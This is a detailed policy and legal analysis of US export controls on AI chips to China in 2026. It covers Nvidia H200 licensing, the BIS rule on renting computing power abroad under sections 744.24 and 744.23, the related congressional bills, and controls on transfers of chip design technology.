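The United States approved sales to about ten Chinese companies in the first half of 2026, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. Each could buy up to 100,000 chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, which cites the Financial Times. If all ten could buy that many, the total would be a million chips, and Nvidia would need to have shipped two million H200s in the United States to deliver them all under the cap. Nvidia says the licences cover "small amounts".

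Few of the chips reached China. Jeffrey Kessler, the Under Secretary of Commerce who runs BIS, told a congressional committee on 14 July that the quantity was "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In the quarter to 26 July, H200s for China brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data centre revenue, or under $890 million. Nvidia also took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its financial year for H200 stock and purchase commitments it no longer needed.

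The main obstacle was Beijing, whose position shifted several times:

- In January, China approved purchases of more than 400,000 H200s by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, according to Geo News' *Nvidia's first H200 chip shipment granted approval to enter China* (2026), which cites Reuters. Chinese companies had ordered over two million.
- By April, officials had reportedly told companies that they would not approve imports except in special cases, such as for research institutions, Flanagan and colleagues wrote.
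- In July, officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers for training models. The total might be under 200,000, and the government wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for running models.
- By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips. The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was judging each purchase separately, and regulators wanted companies to keep most of their allowance in Hong Kong.

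Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November, awaiting Chinese permission to enter the mainland (CNA, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*). US export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so the chips would already have needed a US licence to get there.

The figure of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October. If all of that revenue came from H200s, at an assumed $30,000 each, Nvidia sold 80,000 of them. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) notes that the $2.4 billion covers all licensed Hopper-generation chips, so the true number may be lower. If 600,000 chips are in Hong Kong, Nvidia has probably not yet sold most of them.

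On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China, but gave no reason. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before, amid a scandal that drew attention to Nvidia's Chinese business. An analyst quoted in CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* thought the company wanted to reassure regulators. The licensing policy remains in place, so Nvidia could resume sales if its licences are still valid, and AMD can apply for a licence to sell the MI325X.

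### Approvals for the Gulf

The Commerce Department has approved exports to the Gulf of Nvidia's GB300, a Blackwell-generation chip well above the limits for China. In November 2025 it authorised G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain, a state-backed Saudi AI company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. Microsoft said the same month that it had received licences to send GB300s with the combined computing power of 60,400 A100s to its own data centres in the UAE.

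G42 and Microsoft no longer need a licence based on destination. Humain still needs one because Saudi Arabia remains a D:4 country, but the presumption of approval applies to its applications.

### Should the United States sell H200-class chips to China?

Supporters of the sales first cite the revenue. Huang estimated that the Chinese market for AI chips could reach about $50 billion in the coming years, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*. China once provided at least a fifth of Nvidia's data centre revenue. The US government would also collect $600 million from a 25 per cent tariff on $2.4 billion of chips, if their customs value matched their sale price.

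But Nvidia has grown very quickly without this market. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter to 25 October, up 103 per cent in a year, and licensed sales to China made up about 2 per cent of it. As long as Nvidia cannot make enough of its newest systems, a lost sale in China costs it less than Huang's estimate suggests. The argument would be stronger for a company with spare capacity, or if demand elsewhere fell.

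Supporters of sales to China make a more serious argument about dependence. Developers who use Nvidia's chips also write their programs for its software, which makes it harder to switch. Supporters say that selling to China preserves Nvidia's advantage, while a ban gives Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a protected market to improve in. Kessler defended the January rule on these grounds, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

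The best evidence for this view is that Beijing worries enough about dependence to turn away chips that its own companies want. But this also limits the policy, because if China admits only a small number of H200s and reserves most of the market for local suppliers, US sales can do little to hold those suppliers back. China was already supporting Huawei, Cambricon and others when the United States changed its policy.

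Opponents argue that the sales give Chinese developers computing power they could not otherwise get. The H200 has 6.7 times the TPP of the H20, the best Nvidia data centre chip China could buy before. Chinese chips have yet to match the H200's capabilities, according to CNA. ByteDance and Tencent have each received almost five times as many H200s as DeepSeek had H800s when it trained V3, and the H200 has faster links and memory than the H800. If China let in all 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, it would gain as much TPP as four million H20s.

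Prices suggest that computing power is scarce in China. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. The figure comes from one person, and general demand for AI chips may explain part of the rise. But buyers would not pay such prices if a Chinese chip did the same job for less.

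Opponents also doubt that the conditions can keep the chips from the Chinese military. The exporter must rely largely on the buyer's description of its own procedures, and BIS can do little to check what happens inside a Chinese data centre.

Much of the dispute is about whether an H200 replaces a Chinese chip or adds to China's total supply. It replaces one if the buyer would otherwise have ordered from Huawei and Huawei could have delivered, but adds to the total if Chinese factories already sell everything they can make. In July, Beijing instructed companies to use H200s for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and Chinese chips for running models, which suggests that H200s would add to the total. China could then expand its computing power without giving up its local industry, which supports the opponents' case.

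ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 cards, which are cheaper and less powerful than the H200 and comply with the export rules. The orders are worth over $35 billion at list price, many times Nvidia's licensed sales. They complicate both sides' arguments by suggesting that Nvidia can earn money in China and keep customers on its software without selling the H200, but also that refusing H200 licences would not cut Chinese companies off from American computing power.

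The Trump administration has taken a middle position. It allowed sales of the H200, which is two generations behind Nvidia's newest chips, but did not approve Nvidia's request to sell Blackwell chips to China, according to *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026).

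## Testing a deal that rents out computing power

A company that cannot buy an AI chip may still be able to rent one. Since 19 November 2026, BIS has applied two tests to rentals from data centres outside the United States. The new data centre control in section 744.24 of the EAR depends on how much computing power restricted companies get. The headquarters test in section 744.23(a)(3), which BIS says has covered some rentals since 2023, depends on a restricted company's share of the data centre. Both tests differ from what BIS used to tell cloud companies.

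### BIS's earlier advice

The earlier advice comes from a letter of 13 January 2009, in which BIS (2009) answered a company's questions about cloud computing. BIS reasoned that a provider of computing capacity does not export anything, because it sends its customer no commodity, software or technology. The provider was also not the exporter of any results the customer sent abroad. Providers did not have to ask customers their nationality.

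Even under the letter, a US provider could not knowingly help anyone develop missiles or chemical or biological weapons, and any controlled software or instructions it sent to customers could themselves be exports.

BIS also considered computers exported under a license exception that barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using them, in person or over a network. It said this condition still applied if the owner used the computer to provide a cloud service, unless the cloud spread its work over so many machines that nobody could tell which one a customer was using. So even in 2009 BIS could restrict remote use as a condition of exporting the hardware, although it did not regulate the service.

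BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) applied the same reasoning to programs that customers run on a provider's server without downloading them. BIS partly moved away from this position in May 2025. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) describes the new guidance, which warned chip suppliers and US persons who provide support about training AI models for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. But the guidance concerned models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, so it did not stop a Chinese company from renting chips to train an ordinary commercial model.

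### Who rented chips, and how many

Press reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several large rentals:

- In March 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, according to the Wall Street Journal. The drives held training data, and their employer had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there.
- In November 2025 the same newspaper traced 32 racks of Nvidia's GB200, about 2,300 Blackwell chips, to Jakarta. The Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought them for about $100 million, and the customer was INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai.
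- In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Tencent was using much of the capacity of about 15,000 Blackwell chips through Datasection, a Japanese company.
- In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud.

The White House's claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand fits the same pattern. Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access* also mentions that Nvidia B300 chips were found in a data centre used by the state-owned operator China Telecom.

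The reports on INF Tech, Tencent and ByteDance together involve up to 53,000 Blackwell chips. Those chips have about six times the TPP of the 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent had received under licence by August 2026. The 53,000 total overstates what the Chinese companies were using, because the ByteDance figure was a plan and Tencent did not have all of Datasection's chips. Renting still probably gave these companies more computing power than licensed purchases did.

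Trade figures are weaker evidence because import totals don't show whether chips are used to rent computing power to Chinese companies or for something else. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls on China, according to the National Law Review. Some of those chips serve local companies or American cloud providers, and smugglers may have sent others on to China.

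### What section 744.24 covers

Section 744.24 requires a licence to supply AI chips when the supplier knows that they are going to a data centre that gives restricted companies more than 12 million aggregate TPP. It covers the processors in 3A090, the computers in 4A090, the related .z products, and associated software and technology, but not high-bandwidth memory sold by itself. The processors include gaming cards in 3A090.a, such as the RTX 4090, so a data centre cannot stay below the threshold by using them.

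The National Law Review converted the threshold into hardware:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s (GB300 NVL72) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

For the H200, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96, so a data centre can provide at most 757 H200s to restricted companies without reaching the threshold.

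These are small quantities by industry standards. INF Tech's racks in Jakarta had almost seven times the threshold, and ByteDance's plan for Malaysia was 108 times the threshold. The AI Diffusion Rule would have allowed 26.9 million TPP per customer per year without a licence. In May 2025 BIS told exporters to look closely at data centres of more than 10 megawatts, but 95 servers with eight H200s each exceed the new threshold and draw only about one megawatt.

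TPP measures speed, so the length of a rental seems to make no difference. A rental apparently exceeds the threshold once it includes 758 H200s, whether it lasts an afternoon or four years.

It is less clear whether a data centre has to add up the computing power it provides to all its restricted customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's summary of the control refers to computing power for "an entity", which could mean that the threshold applies to each customer separately. WilmerHale reads the threshold as applying to the combined total for all the restricted companies that a data centre serves. On that reading, an operator that rents 400 H200s each to Tencent and Alibaba provides 12.7 million TPP and is over the threshold. An operator would be wise to assume the stricter reading is right.

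### Linked data centres

The threshold also applies across "linked data centers", which are separate sites that share resources and workloads "as a unified whole" through physical or digital links. An operator therefore cannot avoid the control just by dividing a customer's chips between two buildings.

Suppose an operator has 400 H200s in Johor, Malaysia, and another 400 in Batam, Indonesia. If a Chinese customer can send work to both sites as a single pool, it has access to 12.7 million TPP. If the sites run separately, each provides 6.3 million and neither exceeds the threshold, even though they have the same owner and customer.

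Most large cloud companies connect their sites and move work between them, so this definition could cover a whole region or a worldwide network. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the computing power they provide to restricted companies from the rest. The firm also suggests commenting to BIS on the threshold and the rules for adding up sites. Comments are due by 19 January 2027.

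### Computing power "to or for" a restricted company

The control covers computing power provided "to or for" a restricted company, so the company does not have to be the data centre's customer. According to Holland & Knight, BIS says in the preamble that the control extends to a data centre whose customer trains AI models for a restricted company, helps to train them or provides models to that company.

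A locally owned start-up in Singapore might rent 1,000 H200s in a Japanese data centre to train a model that Alibaba has ordered. The start-up is not a restricted company, but Alibaba is, and the data centre is providing 15.8 million TPP "for" it. A supplier that has reason to know of the arrangement needs a licence to send the chips.

The part about providing models is much harder to apply. A French developer might train a model on rented chips and sell it to 500 companies, one of them Chinese. Read literally, BIS's explanation could cover all the computing power used to train the model. It could also cover only the power the Chinese customer uses to run the model, which might take a handful of chips. Suppliers have to guess which reading applies, and a cautious data centre operator might refuse any customer that does business in China.

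### What the supplier has to know

A supplier needs a licence under section 744.24 only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use when it ships the chips. Under the EAR, "knowledge" includes awareness that the use is highly probable. Suppliers can't easily rely on ignorance, because they must be able to show BIS the information they have collected on the data centre's customers and on who owns or controls them. BIS says in the preamble that the questions about control are meant to stop companies from escaping "through corporate restructurings or spinoffs".

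If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the regulation treats this as a red flag that "presumptively provides you with 'knowledge'" unless the supplier resolves it before going ahead. This wording reconciles the law firms' different summaries of the duty.

An honest data centre operator may also be unable to identify the final users if it leases all its servers to a cloud company that rents them out again. The supplier then has to get this information from the cloud company or apply for a licence. Section 744.24 does not require the supplier to keep checking after delivery, but the supplier will have to ask again for each repeat order.

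### When customers change later

The data centre becomes responsible once it has the chips. If it starts to provide more than 12 million TPP to restricted companies, BIS treats the change of use as an in-country transfer, and whoever makes the transfer needs a licence, even if they took no part in the original sale. WilmerHale points out that data centres run by American companies are not exempt. The five-country rule lets a US cloud company bring chips into Malaysia without a licence, but the company needs one before it rents 758 of the H200s to ByteDance.

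The operator might exceed the legal limit without doing anything unusual. A Chinese customer with 700 H200s could ask for 60 more, or a Chinese group could buy a German customer that already rents 800. In the second case, the chips, the user and perhaps the software stay the same, so it is debatable whether the end use has changed. But the regulation depends on whether the data centre provides computing power to a restricted company, and after the takeover it does.

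### The deadline for existing rentals

Data centres that were serving restricted companies above the threshold before BIS published the rule have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. Counted from 19 November, the period ends on 17 February 2027. Operators that continue without a licence "face future export restrictions".

The deadline is tight because operators must have the licence by then, not just have applied for it, and the ordinary review can take 90 days or longer. An operator that applied on 1 December could still be waiting on 1 March through no fault of its own.

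The legal basis for requiring a licence is also uncertain, because an operator that keeps the same chips and customers has made no export and no change of use. WilmerHale notes that BIS does not identify which prohibition the licence would lift. BIS's guidance of 31 May 2026 let "bona fide" operators keep using chips already in place until further notice, and BIS may regard the new rule as that notice.

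BIS may be able to make operators comply without a clear prohibition. A data centre depends on regular deliveries of new chips, and BIS can write to the centre's suppliers and require a licence for every future shipment to it. Few operators would risk that requirement to serve one customer. An operator that plans to buy no more US chips has less reason to comply.

### The second test: more than half of a data centre

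BIS's reading of the headquarters test sets no minimum amount. According to the preamble, quoted by Holland & Knight, chips are "for" a restricted company if they go to a data centre where that company is the "exclusive or primary (greater than 50 percent of total compute) remote end user".

Four examples show how the two tests differ. In each, a data centre in Japan rents some of its H200s to one restricted company:

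| H200s rented | H200s in the data centre | Aggregate TPP | Share | Over 12 million TPP? | Over 50 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 2,000 | 14.2 million | 45% | Yes | No |
| 600 | 1,000 | 9.5 million | 60% | No | Yes |
| 1,500 | 2,000 | 23.7 million | 75% | Yes | Yes |
| 700 | 2,000 | 11.1 million | 35% | No | No |

The rental of 900 chips needs a licence only under section 744.24, so it was lawful under these two sections before 19 November 2026. The rental of 600 is below the new threshold, and it needs a licence only under BIS's reading of section 744.23(a)(3). If BIS is right, the company that supplied those chips in 2024, knowing who would use them, broke the law.

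The smaller deal may also face a stricter review. BIS judges applications under section 744.24 case by case. Under the version of section 744.23 in force in 2024, it presumed it would refuse applications to supply data centre chips for restricted companies. If that policy still applies to rentals, an operator would find it easier to get permission for 900 chips than for 600.

An operator can also easily change a customer's share. The operator with 1,000 H200s could install 200 more for other customers. The Chinese company's 600 chips would then be exactly half of the total, and neither test would apply. BIS's explanation, as the law firms quote it, does not settle whether empty capacity counts, whether chips that are not controlled count, or whether the shares of two restricted companies with 30 per cent each should be added together.

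Nvidia seems to have used a similar figure before BIS released the rule. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia told data centre operators in early November that at least 51 per cent of their business had to come from non-Chinese companies. An operator that followed this instruction would stay below BIS's 50 per cent line but could still exceed 12 million TPP.

### Has the 50 per cent test applied since 2023?

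BIS says the headquarters test "is not, and has never been" limited to restricted companies that receive the chips. The best argument for this is that the regulation separately describes where the chips are going, so "for an entity" can mean the company that benefits from them. In ordinary English, a data centre that builds a hall of servers for a single Chinese customer has bought those servers for that customer.

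Lawyers have nevertheless been suspicious of the claim, with good reason. Morrison Foerster call BIS's statements about past deals "contestable", Holland & Knight put the word "clarification" in quotation marks, and the National Law Review compares the move to a conjuring trick.

The regulation's own example suggests the opposite. The version that BIS had in force in 2024 illustrated the test with "a PRC-headquartered cloud or data server provider" located outside China, which is a Chinese company that takes delivery of chips and runs them. A Chinese customer of someone else's cloud doesn't take delivery of chips, and BIS had been advising since 2009 that such customers receive no item.

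BIS's later statements did not correct this impression. When it introduced the test in October 2023, it said it was concerned about Chinese use of cloud services and was still considering how to respond, which would be odd if it had just restricted that use. Its guidance of 31 May 2026 was specifically about the scope of the headquarters test, but did not mention companies that rent computing power. The guidance's first sentence describes a requirement for exports "to" restricted companies. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) accordingly advised exporters to find out which of their own customers had Chinese parents, but did not tell them to ask who was renting from those customers.

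A court might well refuse to punish a company for sales made before BIS explained its reading. In *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp.* (2012), the Supreme Court declined to defer to a new Labor Department interpretation that would have made drug companies liable for years of conduct the department had never objected to. A chip supplier could make the same argument about unfair surprise. The argument would be less convincing from a company that helped a Chinese customer design the data centre and put another name on the order, because BIS could say that the Chinese company was the real buyer.

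BIS has asked companies to report past violations. A supplier that reports a 2024 deal may get a lighter penalty, but it also gives BIS evidence against itself for a deal that may not have broken the rules. If it doesn't report the deal, it loses the chance of a lighter penalty and has to hope that BIS's interpretation of the rules is rejected. Deals like those in Jakarta and Osaka are at risk if the Chinese customers used more than half of those data centres and the suppliers knew it.

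### What both tests leave out

**Data centres in the United States.** Chips installed in Virginia have not been exported, and renting them out there is not an in-country transfer, which can take place only in a foreign country. The National Law Review concludes that the rule does not cover computing power rented from US sites. A Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 B200s in Virginia without a licence under section 744.24, as long as the provider did not know of a weapons or military-intelligence use. This fits poorly with the rule's purpose, since the customer can train the same model in the United States as abroad. The main difference is that US authorities can more easily inspect an American site or order it to cut off a customer.

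**Smaller rentals.** A restricted company can use up to 757 H200s at a data centre where it has no more than half of the computing power. DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same TPP as H200s. With 757 chips, the same work would take about five months. The leading models of 2026 need far more computing power than V3, which dates from 2024, so the threshold does restrict frontier work. It still allows a lot of work on smaller models, research and commercial services.

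**Several unlinked providers.** A Chinese company could rent 757 H200s from each of five independent data centres, which would give it 3,785 chips and about 60 million TPP. It would struggle to train one large model across them, because the chips would have to exchange results over slow connections. But it could easily divide other work between the sites, such as answering users' questions, running separate experiments or generating text for later training. If the company used its own software to join the five sites into one pool, they might count as linked data centres, but the five operators would probably not know it had done so.

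The exemption for recommender systems covers only tools that choose or order the commercial products, services or content shown to users. Under the definition quoted by WilmerHale, a tool must be "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for this purpose. A system that chooses the next video on a social media app would normally qualify, but an assistant that writes product descriptions would not, because it generates new content. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, the exemption also excludes systems that incorporate a model capable of generating content, even if they only rank things.

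That last condition could exclude many modern recommender systems, because developers increasingly build them with language models, which are good at working out what a video or product is about. ByteDance might have to keep an older design to qualify, or apply for a licence. The word "exclusively" also rules out using the servers for recommendations by day and training a chatbot at night.

The exemption is part of section 744.24 and does not appear to apply to the 50 per cent test. A data centre that uses most of its chips for ByteDance's video recommendations could therefore be exempt under the new control but still need a licence under BIS's reading of the old one. BIS says recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security, so it may not have intended this result.

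Processors below the 3A090 thresholds do not count towards the 12 million TPP limit. A data centre could rent 10,000 H20s, with a combined TPP of 23.7 million, to a Chinese company, and its total under section 744.24 would be zero. A more powerful chip would be excluded only if it was not subject to the EAR, which is rare because so many factories use American equipment.

BIS even claims authority over Huawei's best-known AI chips. In its May 2025 guidance, it presumed that companies had designed or made the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D in breach of US rules, so anyone who uses them anywhere risks a violation, as Crowell & Moring explain. But BIS has little practical control over a Malaysian data centre that buys only from Huawei, because no American supplier is involved who could question the data centre or withhold the next delivery.

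### Does BIS have the authority?

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, does not mention remote access, so BIS has written the control as a restriction on supplying chips and on changing their use. The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has considerably narrowed its earlier position on cloud services but has not entirely overturned it.

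BIS has a strong legal case when the chips have not yet left the supplier. It has long required licences for ordinary goods because of what the buyer will do with them, and the 2009 letter shows that it already limited who could use some exported computers over a network. It also has an argument for chips already abroad, because the 2018 Act itself defines an in-country transfer as a change in end use or end user.

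That definition could cover too much. If a data centre changes a chip's end use whenever it takes a new customer, cloud companies make thousands of transfers a day, and BIS was wrong from the start to advise that they export nothing. BIS can avoid this conclusion by saying that only a change to a prohibited use matters. But taking a new customer would then count as a "transfer" only because of who the customer is, which comes close to regulating the service.

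Opponents also point out that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend the 2018 Act to remote access. WilmerHale infers from this that BIS thought it needed the change. Congress has described the bill as an expansion of the agency's authority. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, because agencies often try to avoid lawsuits by asking Congress to confirm powers they believe they already have.

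A challenge could take years to reach a court. The 2018 Act exempts BIS from the usual law on judicial review of agency decisions, so a company would probably have to raise the point as a defence after BIS had penalised it, or argue that BIS had plainly gone beyond its powers. If a court took the case, it would not have to accept BIS's view of the statute, because the Supreme Court ended that kind of deference to agencies in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

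### The Remote Access Security Act and the defence bill

Congress could remove most of the doubt about future rentals by enacting the Remote Access Security Act. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, but it has not become law. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that it would let the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to controlled equipment if the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. BIS could then regulate the rental itself without having to find an export or a change of use, so it might also be able to cover data centres in the United States.

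The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and supporters would then have to introduce it again. Democrats will control both chambers of the new Congress, with majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

A different bill may become law first. In early November the White House added provisions on Chinese use of overseas data centres to the AI Overwatch Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). BIS released its own rule about a week later. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent was needed agreed to include the Act in the annual defence bill.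 Both chambers still have to pass the defence bill, but Congress has done so every year for half a century.

If the provisions become law, the dispute over BIS's authority will matter much less for new rentals. It will still matter for deals made between November 2023 and the date of the new law, because courts do not normally read a new law as making past conduct illegal.

### Should Chinese companies be able to rent the chips?

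The Korea Times, citing The Information, reports that Nvidia has been among the strongest opponents in Washington of limits on Chinese use of overseas data centres. The industry argues more broadly that restrictions lead customers to do without American products. A former congressman makes this argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), which opposes the AI Overwatch Act and two other chip bills. He voted in 1998 to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as weapons, and says foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts.

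The comparison is partly valid for data centres in Asia that depend on Chinese customers, since they now have a reason to buy chips that BIS cannot control. But the article's main figure does not show that they are buying them. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, and it shipped them inside China, where Nvidia can sell little anyway. Data centres elsewhere would need a supplier with chips to spare and would have to accept the legal risk of using Huawei's.

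In Congress, both parties support the restrictions. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Republican Jim Banks and Democrat Elizabeth Warren, the senators behind the AI Overwatch Act, want to go further and close the "various pathways" by which China gets advanced chips. China's foreign ministry accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security too far and breaking understandings between the two countries.

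Rush Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, attributed the rule's timing to the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive and a former executive of Megaspeed, according to VOA. BIS could have acted earlier, since the press had been reporting large rentals for more than a year. Even if Doshi is right about the politics, they are little guide to whether the policy is sensible.

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that governments can control computing power more precisely when it is rented rather than sold, because a provider can limit how much a customer uses and suspend access at any time. Nobody can do this with an H200 that has been sold to a company in China. On this view, it makes little sense to license H200 sales to Chinese companies while making it harder for the same companies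 to use H200s in Japan.

The argument for renting is weaker for Blackwell chips, which the United States will not allow companies to sell to China. Renting gives Chinese developers access to better hardware than they could buy, and they keep the trained model even if the provider later cuts them off. Providers can also only act on problems they notice, and many do not check what their customers run.

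BIS could still use the new control to supervise rentals, because it reviews applications under section 744.24 case by case. For example, it might allow a Chinese bank to rent 1,000 H200s on condition that the data centre keeps records and reports large training runs. If it refuses nearly every application, the 12 million TPP threshold will work as a cap, and Chinese companies will have a strong reason to split their work among many small providers.

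## Testing an agreement that passes on chip know-how

A Chinese company that can neither buy nor rent enough American chips can design its own and have a factory outside China make them. The National Law Review lists this as one of three routes to computing power that the November 2026 rule tries to close, alongside renting and diversion. The company needs know-how to do this, which it might get through a patent licence, a joint venture, a design-services contract or by hiring engineers. None of these agreements itself needs a BIS licence, but handing over controlled technology under one may. The exporter therefore has to check each thing it promises to hand over under the agreement.

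### What counts as technology

The Bureau of Industry and Security treats information as technology if it is needed to develop, produce, use, install, maintain or repair an item. Technology can take the form of a drawing, a design file, a spoken explanation or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine.

For AI chips, the main entry is 3E001, which covers technology to develop or produce 3A090 chips. The equivalent for 4A090 computers is 4E001, which also covers technology for their "use". BIS defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and has long required technology to cover all six, so a manual that only explains how to run a server does not qualify.

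Both entries cover only "required" technology, meaning the part "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance. BIS gives the example of a product it controls at 400 MHz and above. Methods A, B and C let a factory make the product at up to 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes it to 400 or more, so only D and E are "required".

This test is hard to apply to AI chips, because a designer can raise a chip's TPP by repeating the same core. Suppose an American company has designed a core with a TPP of 100. A chip with 12 of these cores has a TPP of 1,200 and is below every threshold, while a chip with 50 has a TPP of 5,000 and falls under 3A090.a. If the company licenses the core to a firm in Shanghai, it can argue that the core is like methods A to C and that only the technology for joining 50 cores is required. BIS could reply that an efficient core makes the bigger chip possible.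 Under the definition, different products may share required technology, so the core technology may be required even if a weaker chip also uses it.

Later help can also need a licence even if the original transfer did not. Under a note to the definition, modifying a design creates a new item, and technology for the modified design counts as technology for the new item. If American engineers help the Shanghai firm turn the 12-core chip into the 50-core one, they are supplying technology for a 3A090.a chip.

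### Release and deemed exports

People export technology by sending it abroad or by "releasing" it to a foreign person. They release it by explaining it to that person or by letting them inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology. A laboratory tour is not a release if the visitors see only closed cabinets.

Releasing chip know-how to a foreign person inside the United States is a deemed export. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (2012) treated it as an export to the person's "home country or countries". BIS now counts only the person's latest citizenship or permanent residency, so it treats an engineer born in China who has since become a Canadian citizen as Canadian. US permanent residents and refugees with protected status are not foreign persons for this purpose.

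BIS has largely exempted AI chip designers from this rule. Under its October 2023 wording, the licence requirement for AI chips and their technology did not apply to deemed exports. A company could show a Chinese engineer in its California office a file explaining how a 3A090 chip works, but needed a licence to email that file to Shanghai. Companies should check whether the November 2026 amendments kept this wording. The exclusion does not cover older entries such as 3E002, which controls technology for certain powerful processor cores.

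### Going through a contract

Suppose an American company agrees to help a firm in Shanghai make a data centre chip with a TPP of 8,000. Several of the promises in the contract need a licence:

| What the contract promises | Licence needed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The right to use ten patents | No | The firm gets permission and no unpublished information |
| Circuit designs and layout files for the chip | Yes | 3E001 technology |
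| Weekly calls to solve design problems | Yes, if the engineers discuss required technology | Speaking can release technology |
| Designs for a server board that holds the chip | Yes | 4E001 technology |
| A published manual for the chip's instruction set | No | Published information |
| The design of a simple power-control chip | Not under the AI chip rules | Not required for 3A090 performance, though other entries may apply |

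BIS would probably refuse the licences. According to Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements* (2026), case-by-case review for China covers only commodities, and BIS presumes denial for the other items under these controls. BIS will therefore consider letting Tencent buy an H200, but it presumes denial of a licence to share the chip's design with Tencent. The difference is reasonable, because a company that has the design can have any number of chips made instead of coming back to buy more.

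The five-country requirement also covers related technology, according to Steptoe. An American company that shares 3A090 designs with an independent contractor in Malaysia may therefore have needed a licence since 19 November.

The rules are less clear when the recipient is a Chinese company's design office in Munich. Holland & Knight describe the headquarters test as a control on hardware. If that is right, the test would not require a licence to send the office chip technology, as long as the sender had no reason to know that the technology would go on to China. That condition may be hard to meet, because a Chinese parent is likely to want its German engineers' work.

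### What escapes

A patent licence alone falls outside the controls because patents are public. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.10 Patents and standards-related activity* excludes technology in a patent or a published application from the EAR. But a patent seldom contains enough detail to build a competitive chip, so licensees often also ask for documents and training. These can need an export licence even if the parties call the whole deal a patent licence.

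The Bureau of Industry and Security also excludes from its controls published information, the results of fundamental research, university courses listed in a catalogue and work on open standards. A professor can therefore teach chip architecture to a class that includes Chinese students. The exclusions also cover RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone can use to design a processor. In 2023, members of Congress from both parties asked the Commerce Department to restrict American work on RISC-V with China. That would be difficult without restricting open standards generally, and Chinese engineers already have the specification.

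The controls do not cover general engineering skill because it is not information about a particular controlled item. An engineer who leaves Nvidia for a Chinese company can take along years of experience in managing projects and finding faults. But revealing Nvidia's unpublished methods for a 3A090 chip is a release of technology, even if the engineer carries no documents. BIS would have trouble proving what the engineer said in conversation, and Nvidia might learn of it only when a similar product appeared.

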